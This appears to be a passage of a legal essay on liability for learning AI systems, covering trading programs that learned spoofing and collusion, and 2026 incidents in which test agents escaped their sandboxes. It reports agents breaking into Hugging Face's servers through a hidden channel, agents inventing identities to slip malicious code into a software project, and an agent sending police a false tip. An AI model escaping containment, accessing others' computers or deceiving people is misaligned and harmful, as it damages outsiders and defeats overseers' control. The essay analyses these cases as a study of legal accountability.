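Takanobu Mizuta tested whether a program would discover market manipulation if its builder did not intend it to. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), he used a genetic algorithm, which tries many strategies, keeps those that earn most and recombines them. The strategies traded in an artificial market, where their orders moved the price. The most profitable strategy the algorithm found was manipulation. It could not have found this by training on recorded prices, because those don't react to new orders. A firm's choice of training environment is therefore some evidence of what it should have expected its program to learn.

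In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated stock market and trained a second program to recognise the pattern. He then replaced the spoofer with a learning program rewarded only for profit, and it learned spoofing as its best strategy. When he used the recogniser to reduce the program's reward for spoofing, it stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. This removes the excuse that nothing can be done about a program that finds its own strategies, but the remedy works only for kinds of manipulation that someone has already taught the recogniser to spot.

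Trading programs can also learn to coordinate. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated several Q-learning programs that had the same private information about an asset. Each could profit by trading on it, but heavy trading moves the price and uses up the profit. The programs learned to hold back and earned more than they would have by competing.

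The programs did this in two ways. In markets with little random trading, where a price change revealed much about what rivals had done, they traded cautiously until the price suggested that one of them had traded more heavily, and then all traded heavily for a while. That resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found in pricing programs. In noisier markets there was no punishment. A program that tried a large trade and had bad luck gave it a low score and stopped trying it, so it never learned that the trade was usually profitable. All the programs made this mistake, so they all traded too cautiously. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call it "artificial stupidity", and it is a difficult case for any test of intent because the programs were not responding to one another.

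These laboratory demonstrations used markets much simpler than a real exchange, without surveillance staff or rival firms. Regulators already treat the risk as more than theoretical. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without their managers intending or knowing it. A compliance officer who has read that warning will find it harder to claim she never considered the possibility. But reading a warning about trading models in general is far from knowing that her own firm's program is spoofing.

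### Europe's test of effects

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines most manipulation by its effects. Under Article 12, an order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it is likely to hold a price at an artificial level. The trader has a defence if she had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Article 12 expressly covers algorithmic trading and the cancelling of orders. Intent matters under a companion directive on criminal penalties, and can affect the size of a fine.

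Coscia's programs also traded on a London exchange, and in July 2013 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined him about £600,000. British law at the time followed an earlier EU directive and did not require intent for market abuse. The authority found that he had acted deliberately, but it could also have penalized a firm whose program had learned the same pattern.

An effects test still depends partly on purpose. Anyone could have accepted Coscia's large orders while they stood, so in one sense they were genuine offers, but they misled people about whether he wanted to trade. The European Commission's supplementary rules of 2016 still describe spoofing in terms of orders with "no intention to be executed". An investigator trying to distinguish between a system that has learned to spoof and a clumsy market maker may therefore need the retraining test in Europe too, though as evidence that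 the signal was false, not that anyone was guilty.

The coordination that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found fits poorly under Article 12. Each program sent only genuine orders and traded less than it would have under competition. Other investors lost out because prices carried less information, but it is hard to identify a false signal.

### Putting something else in place of machine intent

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a law that depends on intent could favor anyone who uses a program in place of an employee. They propose objective standards. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, much as courts read a contract by what its words would mean to a reasonable person. Courts could also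 impose a duty of care or strict liability, neither of which requires a mental state. In each case, the people and companies behind the program would be responsible.

The presumption works well when the foreseeable consequence is itself the harm. If a program breaks into a computer, it matters little whether the program "meant" to. The presumption works badly for spoofing, because every market maker can foresee cancelling most of its orders. A court would have to presume an intent to mislead, and could do so fairly only if it knew the orders were misleading. There is also a strong objection to imprisoning a person for an intention that a court has only presumed, so Ayres and Balkin's approach is easier to defend for fines, damages and orders to change a system.

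Courts attribute to a company what its employees knew and intended. Doing this for a learning system is harder because a court must decide which employees count, and sometimes which company. The developer knows how the system learns, while the user knows what it is doing in a particular market. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer whose firm had built software for a trader who later admitted spoofing. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them in 2019. Thakkar had built what the trader ordered, but the government could not convince the jury that he shared the trader's purpose. The developer of a general-purpose trading model would be even less involved in any one customer's plans.

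Knowledge can also be scattered within a single company. One engineer may know that a test environment leaks, another may know what the model can do, and a third may decide when to run it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this when an offence requires a particular intent, because a company could then be convicted even though nobody in it did anything wrong.

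California has taken a more limited step. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability. The section does not establish intent or knowledge, so if a statute punishes only those who act knowingly, the plaintiff still has to prove that someone had that knowledge.

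### The breaches of summer 2026

Lawyers soon had real events to apply the section to. OpenAI had been testing how well an internal research model could conduct cyberattacks. It ran many copies of the model as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment meant to be sealed off. The agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July. A later lawsuit, quoting OpenAI's account of the test, describes about 1,200 agents in contact through a hidden channel, of which about 700 took part, according to *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026). The agents were looking for data that would help them score better.

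That same summer, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes further cases reported on 4 August. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had invented identities to persuade people to accept malicious code into a real software project. OpenAI reported two more incidents, including one in which a model broke into a real website. European regulators have since questioned Anthropic and OpenAI.

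The breaches had features of both laboratory tests and incidents in the field. The developers set up the tests and asked for attacks, so the willingness to attack was elicited behaviour. But the intrusions were real, and the servers belonged to other people. Harm can therefore be shown without extrapolating from a simulation, and the argument is now about what the developers knew beforehand.

### The LASST lawsuit

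On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. Victims can sue under section 502 itself, but Hugging Face has not joined the case. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs who have lost money or property sue over business practices that break another law. It seeks an injunction but not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

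LASST may struggle to show that it has suffered a loss. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that staff "diverted dozens of hours" to brief regulators and others about the breach. The argument is reasonable, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. The question of loss also affects section 1714.46, which concerns harm "to the plaintiff". The agents obviously harmed Hugging Face, but LASST has to persuade a judge that they also harmed LASST.

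*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges knowledge in two ways: that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

LASST has unusually vivid evidence for its claim about the agents. An independent report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Coscia's programs left no such record. But *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, found that models which had used a hint to answer a question often failed to mention it in their reasoning. The agents' admissions may be more reliable than such omissions, since the agents had nothing obvious to gain by writing them. The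 legal obstacle is larger. Section 502 applies to persons, and courts attribute to a company the knowledge of its human agents, but they have no settled rule for software agents.

### What OpenAI knew before the breach

The claim about employees depends on dates. Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint gives this sequence, which no court has yet tested:

| Date in 2026 | What LASST alleges | What it could show about OpenAI's staff |
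|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet | Knowledge only if somebody noticed |
| 26 June | Agents took control of an internal system | Knowledge only if somebody noticed |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the compromised system offline | Somebody knew that something was wrong |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests | A decision made with that knowledge |
| 10–11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The result that LASST says OpenAI knowingly caused |

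The two days between the shutdown and the restart matter most. If the staff who restarted the tests knew only that agents had damaged an internal tool, they knew of a fault in the test environment. If they also knew that agents had reached the internet, they were aware of a risk to outsiders, and restarting without a reliable fix looks reckless. Recklessness would still not meet the "knowingly" requirement in section 502, unless a court accepts that the staff avoided finding out more. To prove actual knowledge, LASST would probably need messages showing that someone expected the agents to enter other companies' computers.

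Other incidents help prove intent or knowledge only if OpenAI knew of them in time. The complaint also describes an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software, but Constantin notes that the attack came to light after July. An attack undiscovered by OpenAI is evidence of carelessness because it shows poor monitoring, but it can't show what the staff knew or intended on 7 July.

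Test results raise a further question about knowledge when a company runs a system many times. If earlier tests show agents escaping in one run out of 1,000, the chance of at least one escape is about 10% in 100 independent runs. In 10,000 such runs it is above 99.99%, so an escape is practically certain, though no single run is likely to go wrong. The law professor Kenneth Simons examined this problem in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). Courts don't usually treat a builder as knowingly killing someone merely because deaths are predictable on large construction projects. They may be less forgiving of a developer that could make the environment safer at little cost and doesn't have permission from the people at risk.

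LASST's proposed injunction would leave much of this unsettled because it would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, or causing access to them, through its agents. After another escape, the two sides could have the same argument about knowledge, although OpenAI would find it much harder to claim that it was surprised.

### California's own lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a second case over the breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the law against conduct that endangers the community. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people lost and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. As a public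 prosecutor, Bonta does not have to show a loss of his own.

His complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test the models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Staff who ignored a sign had seen it and may have been reckless, whereas staff who missed it were careless at most. According to the complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned of the escape only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

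The state can win part of its case without resolving this. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state must show that such statements were likely to deceive people, but not that the company meant to deceive them. Internal test results could be evidence that the promises were untrue.

A public nuisance claim may require more. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes. But it allowed the trial judge to infer their knowledge from circumstantial evidence, including what was known about lead at the time. A court that treated OpenAI the same way could consider published experiments as well as the company's own tests. The complaint alleges that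 OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The total will matter less than how many of those losses came before 10 July and who heard about them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the breach. He added that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could hurt the company on the question of knowledge. If OpenAI had identified the problem before July, it was aware of the risk when it restarted the tests.

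## Negligence, product liability and strict liability

A plaintiff who cannot prove what a developer's staff knew may still be able to show that the company was careless. In a *negligence* claim, she must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. The danger must have been *foreseeable*, meaning that a reasonable developer would have anticipated it, even if nobody at the company did. A published laboratory result helps her because it gives every developer, including those not involved in the experiment, a reason to anticipate the harm.

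The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer tests agents that attack computers. An escape would cost outsiders $50 million, and a fully isolated test network that costs $100,000 would prevent one. Before anyone has seen an agent escape, a reasonable engineer might put the chance at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then $5,000, so the developer may do without the network. Researchers then publish an experiment in which agents escaped 5% of the time. The developer's set-up is different, and its engineers think there is only a one-in-ten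 chance that the result applies to it. That raises the chance of an escape to about 1 in 200 and the expected loss to $250,000, so leaving out the network is now negligent even though the agents have not changed.

A weaker result may oblige the developer only to investigate further. If the chance that the result carries over is 1%, the expected loss is about $25,000 and the network is not worth its $100,000 cost. But if a $5,000 test would settle whether the result carries over, the developer could run it first and buy the network only if it does. In that 1% of cases, the developer would spend $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2.5 million. This makes the test worth about $24,000, nearly five times its price.

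Courts expect more of experts than of other people. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to follow the research and test their products. By that standard, a company that builds pricing agents should know the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, though a shop that rents one probably need not. A developer also can't rely on industry custom as a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, on which they would have heard a storm warning, even though most of the industry had not adopted them.

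It is now hard for developers to argue that an agent's escape from a test environment was unforeseeable. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports four cases in which Anthropic's models gained access to outside systems during testing, and three companies that Google's Gemini hacked in May 2026. The argument will be weaker for a developer whose agents escape in 2027 than for one whose agents escaped in May 2026.

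Customers who overpay because two pricing programs learned to collude are unlikely to recover the overcharge through a negligence claim, however foreseeable such collusion becomes. Negligence law mainly protects people from injury and property damage, and courts rarely let them recover purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income in negligence.

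### A dog known to be dangerous

Knowledge of a danger has a stronger effect under an older rule about animals. Someone who keeps a tiger is *strictly liable* for the harm it does, meaning she must pay however careful she was. Traditionally, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if she knew, or had reason to know, that her dog had a dangerous tendency unusual for dogs. Lawyers call this the "one free bite" rule, but the name is misleading because a dog can reveal its tendency before it bites anyone, for example by lunging at visitors.

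If the same rule applied to learning systems, a laboratory demonstration could be treated like the lunge. A developer would owe only reasonable care until a test revealed a dangerous tendency, and would then be liable for any harm that tendency caused. Under the Hand comparison, by contrast, a developer that responds to the test with adequate precautions is not liable if harm occurs anyway.

The tendency has to be unusual for the kind of animal, and it has to cause the harm. If one model deceives its users far more often than its competitors do, its developer is in the position of the dog owner. If every large model deceives its users, the behaviour is normal for the category, and the tiger is the better comparison. A developer that knows its model breaks out of test environments would not be strictly liable under this rule if the model gave someone bad medical advice.

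The rule fits elicited behaviour less well. An owner learns about her dog from what it does in ordinary life, whereas a tester may have spent weeks provoking a model. A court would need to know whether anything like that provocation could happen in use. Judges developed the rule for animals, and a legislature would probably have to extend it to software. Many American states have gone further for dogs, with statutes that make owners liable even for a first bite.

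### Whether liability discourages testing

A developer may prefer not to test its model if a bad result increases what the developer may have to pay. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous tendency. If the model has this tendency, it will cause $10 million of harm on average unless the developer spends $2 million to remove the tendency. A $100,000 test would show whether the model has it.

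| When the developer has to pay for the harm | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it knew of the tendency | $0 | $300,000 |
| If a reasonable test would have revealed it | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Always (strict liability) | $1 million | $300,000 |

The $300,000 is the price of the test plus a 10% chance of paying for the fix. Only the first rule rewards companies for not knowing about a risk. The economist Steven Shavell reached the same conclusion in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Strict liability gives companies good reason to investigate, and so does negligence if courts treat a failure to investigate as carelessness.

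The second rule may work less well in practice than in the table. A victim has to persuade a court that a test nobody ran would have found the danger, and the developer's own engineers are best placed to know whether it would have. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove this. Strict liability also encourages developers to invent tests that no court would have thought of requiring.

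Lawmakers could instead protect developers that test. American federal courts already refuse to treat a safety improvement made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, partly because companies might otherwise put off improvements. The same protection for test results would hurt victims' cases much more, since an internal test of the actual product is often their best evidence. A narrower protection might cover only results that the developer promptly reports and acts on. None of these proposals deals with outside researchers, whose access a developer can restrict if it fears what they will publish.

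### Design defects and warnings

In a product liability claim, the court examines the product more than the company's conduct. The American Law Institute's influential summary of the law treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design defect claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI.

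Courts have long accepted laboratory evidence of design defects. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld damages for a boy badly burned in a fire after another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and improvements would have cost a few dollars per car. The jury awarded $125 million in *punitive damages*, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation, and the trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million. A crash test is persuasive because a collision on a track is physically much like one on a road. A simulated market resembles a real one less closely, so an expert would have to defend the comparison.

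The most useful experiment compares two versions of the product. One version of David Byrd's trading program made money without spoofing, which is good evidence that a reasonable alternative existed. When instructed not to collude, GPT-5-mini set prices barely above cost. This is weaker evidence, because few shops would accept such prices.

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. Warnings cost little, so a laboratory result that is too uncertain to require a redesign may still require a warning. If Fish and colleagues' results carry over to a particular pricing agent, its developer could tell shops that certain instructions lead to higher prices. But warnings to users would not reach other people who could be harmed, such as the shops' customers or a company whose servers an escaped agent attacks. Long lists of behaviours seen only in tests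 might also lead users to ignore the few that matter.

If nobody could have discovered the defect, most American courts will not hold the maker responsible for failing to design around it or warn of it. New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected that argument for asbestos in 1982 but limited its decision two years later. In Europe, the argument is a formal defence, which the EU has just rewritten.

### The EU's new product liability law

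The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products and expressly counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, the directive's preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers.

Suppose a company releases an AI assistant in January 2027 that organises files on home computers. In June, researchers publish an experiment in which it deletes files to free up space. In September it deletes a customer's family photographs.

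The directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use professionally, so the customer has a claim. The assistant is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court must consider how the assistant's ability to keep learning after release affects it. Manufacturers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but the company cannot use that defence for software under its control, including software it can update. The company is also responsible if it fails to supply an update needed for safety.

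The company might still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but it would have to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" made discovery impossible, either at release or while it controlled the product. It still controlled the assistant in September, so the June experiment should defeat this defence. If the photographs had disappeared in March, the question would be whether anyone could have found the defect by then, whatever the company itself had tested, so avoiding tests does not help a company use this defence.

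In a 1997 case about the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, not what is usual in the industry, but that it must have been accessible. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, an adviser to the court described a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. A public paper on language models would easily count as accessible, but a rival developer's confidential test result probably would not.

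Laboratory evidence can also help the customer prove her case. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its internal tests. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that a defect is likely. An experiment on the same assistant under ordinary conditions could be enough to show this. The company can try to rebut either presumption. If the company never tested its product, it has no results to disclose, and the customer depends more on outside research.

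Most of the harms in this area fall outside the directive. It compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property, loss of data and the losses that result from these. Hugging Face could not claim under it, nor could a shopper who overpaid. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, a bank that leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not change that, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

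The directive applies to products released after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which left a one-day gap between the old law and the new. The EU corrected the date in May 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law, so a model released in November 2026 may not be covered by the new rules until its developer changes it substantially.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December, and not all are ready. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. Until Austria passes its law, an injured Austrian would have to rely on the old national rules, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can, or seek compensation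 from the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ on the defence for undiscoverable defects. Countries that already refuse it may continue to do so. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it under the 1985 law. Other countries may remove it for particular products if they can justify this in the public interest. If a country removed it for AI models, liability there would not depend on when a defect was discovered in the laboratory.

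In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that the product liability directive does not cover, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The proposal would have made negligence easier to prove by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's fault had caused what its system did. Both companies and individuals could have used it.

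In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full rulebook. The Act may prevent some breaches and lets regulators fine developers, but it does not compensate victims. A company that suffers a breach still has to rely on national negligence law, which differs across the 27 member states.

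### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts apply strict liability to an activity if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI should be treated as an ultrahazardous activity, subject to strict liability. AI models are getting better at breaking into computers, and no known safeguard reliably stops them, so some risk remains after every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, juries would not have to decide what careful development means in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro would let victims recover the full loss from either the company hosting a model or the company using it, including when the harm occurs during testing.

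Strict liability also affects how often companies do something dangerous. Suppose each run of a test, done with all reasonable care, still causes $50 of expected harm to outsiders and is worth $20 to the developer. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing for that harm and keeps running the test, but under strict liability it stops because it would expect to pay more in damages than the test is worth.

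Porcaro calls OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face a "perfect example", but he also says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. That sounds like carelessness, which negligence law can already deal with. For a similar reason, Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), where a railway sued a chemical company over a toxic leak from a tank car. He found that reasonable care would have prevented the leak. Porcaro would have better evidence if a model broke out in a laboratory demonstration even though the testers had used the best safeguards available.

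The two legal conditions also cause problems. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally required a risk of *physical* harm, and data theft is not physical harm. Whether an activity is in common use depends on how a court defines it. Huge numbers of people use chatbots, but only a few organisations test new models on cyberattacks. A rule for that kind of testing would be much easier to defend than one for AI in general.

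Policy objections remain even if the doctrine fits. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, points out that a model's behaviour depends on its user as well as its developer. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses. Developers of open models have little control over how people use them, and a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the work itself. Strict liability can also discourage useful products, because a developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

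Mackenzie Arnold proposed a narrower rule in a statement published by the office of Senator Chuck Schumer. Developers would be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Negligence law would still cover ordinary mistakes. But the harms under strict liability are the most likely to exceed what a developer can pay.

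### Losses larger than the company

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $100 million, so a $10 million precaution that removes the risk is worth buying. But a developer with only $1 billion in assets can pay no more than that. Its expected payment is $1 million, so it will not spend $10 million on the precaution. Strict liability does not help, because the developer goes bankrupt whichever rule the court applies. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that once a loss is large enough to ruin a company, making the possible harm even larger costs the company nothing.

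A company with $10 billion in assets would expect to pay $10 million, so it would just break even on the precaution. The problem is therefore worst for small developers and for the largest disasters, the most extreme of which would leave no court to award damages.

Compulsory insurance can help with losses that insurers are able to cover. If the law required the developer to insure itself for $20 billion, an insurer would expect to pay out $20 million and would charge at least that much. The developer would then spend $10 million on the precaution if doing so saved most of the premium. Insurers have no past claims to help them price a new kind of AI risk, so they would have to rely heavily on test results. They may also refuse to insure such large sums. American nuclear plants, which face a similar difficulty, share the cost of a serious accident through an industry pool of about $16 billion.

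### Paying for warning signs

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil claims that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that courts make developers pay for these *uninsurable* risks before any such disaster happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he limits these damages to harms that a court can compensate in practice and that are correlated with an uninsurable risk. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

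In a simple version, the punitive award is

*D* = *p* × (*L* − *A*) / *q*

Here *p* is the chance of the disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *A* the most the developer could pay and *q* the chance of a smaller incident that signals the same danger. If the developer with $1 billion also faces a 20% chance that an agent breaks into another company and causes $5 million of damage, the punitive award is 0.001 × $99 billion / 0.2, or $495 million. With compensation, the developer would pay $500 million for the break-in, which adds $100 million to its expected costs. It would buy the $10 million precaution if this prevented both the break-in and the disaster.

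If the smaller incident had only a 5% chance of occurring, the award would rise to nearly $2 billion, which the developer could not pay either. Insurance is therefore central to the proposal. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which Weil would outline insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers would have to ensure that the policies covered punitive damages, because California and some other states forbid companies to insure against them.

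A developer might respond by preventing the warning signs and leaving the disaster just as likely. Suppose it can afford only one of two precautions. Better monitoring would prevent 90% of the smaller break-ins but none of the disasters. Safer training would halve the chance of both. Monitoring would save $90 million in expected payments and training would save about $50 million, so the developer would choose monitoring. But monitoring would prevent only $0.9 million of expected harm to everyone else, compared with about $50 million for training.

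When a reader raised this problem in response to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that it was real and said the size of the award should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. That would remove much of the incentive to choose monitoring, but courts would have to estimate this reduction as well as the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If experts disagreed about whether that chance was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, the award in the example could be $495 million or about $5 million.

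The US Constitution may also limit such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the award in the example is 99 times the compensation. But ten years earlier, the court had upheld a much higher ratio because the defendant's conduct could have caused far more harm than it did. Weil could rely on that case, although the potential harm there was much easier to estimate. A fine set by statute might be easier to defend in court, and it would not give one victim a payment based on the danger to everyone.

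Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that some disasters may come without a smaller incident first, and that liability cannot easily make a company pay for the risks it creates by provoking its competitors to race. A laboratory demonstration does not trigger the damages either, because nobody has suffered a loss. Even an incident outside the laboratory may do too little harm for a lawsuit. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's agents partly filled in visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder, which they flagged as spam. The behaviour may be an important warning, but it is hard to see who could sue and for how much.

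In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives, mainly because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. This is a good argument where smaller incidents are common and victims can sue. But where the only warning comes from a test, a regulator can require a precaution before anyone has been harmed and can sue.

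### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think lawsuits would work better than new rules. Eastland also reports that few precedents show how careful developers have to be. As of early December 2026, none of the federal proposals to settle that question is known to have become law.

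Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, it would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that plaintiffs could show either that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. Experiments comparing two versions of a model would help show that a reasonable alternative existed. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says raises concerns about fairness.

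In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill that would instead protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, in return for transparency. NBC News reported that the protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer that ignored a serious test result could therefore lose that protection.

Other proposals would write a duty of care into federal law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft from March that would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. A regulator with that power could ask, before anyone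 was harmed, how a developer had responded to a published experiment.

After the summer's breaches, lawmakers proposed liability rules for AI agents. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Nicholas Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). That could help companies such as Hugging Face that have no contract with the developer whose agents attacked them. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict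 liability for developers instead.

The choice between recklessness and strict liability would affect how much developers test. Recklessness usually depends on what the developer knew. Published experiments could help a victim prove that knowledge, but a developer's own tests would often be the most damaging evidence. If recklessness were the only basis for liability, a developer that had never run such tests would often have a better defence than one that had.

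## How much laboratory evidence regulators have needed to act

A regulator that wants to prevent a harm has to decide how much a laboratory result proves. Food and chemicals regulators have faced this problem for decades, because they often know that a substance harms laboratory animals but not whether it harms people. Legal standards for such evidence vary widely. Tumours in one sex of one species can be enough to ban a food dye, but a judge may refuse to let a jury hear evidence of tumours in mice.

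### A ban that rats can trigger

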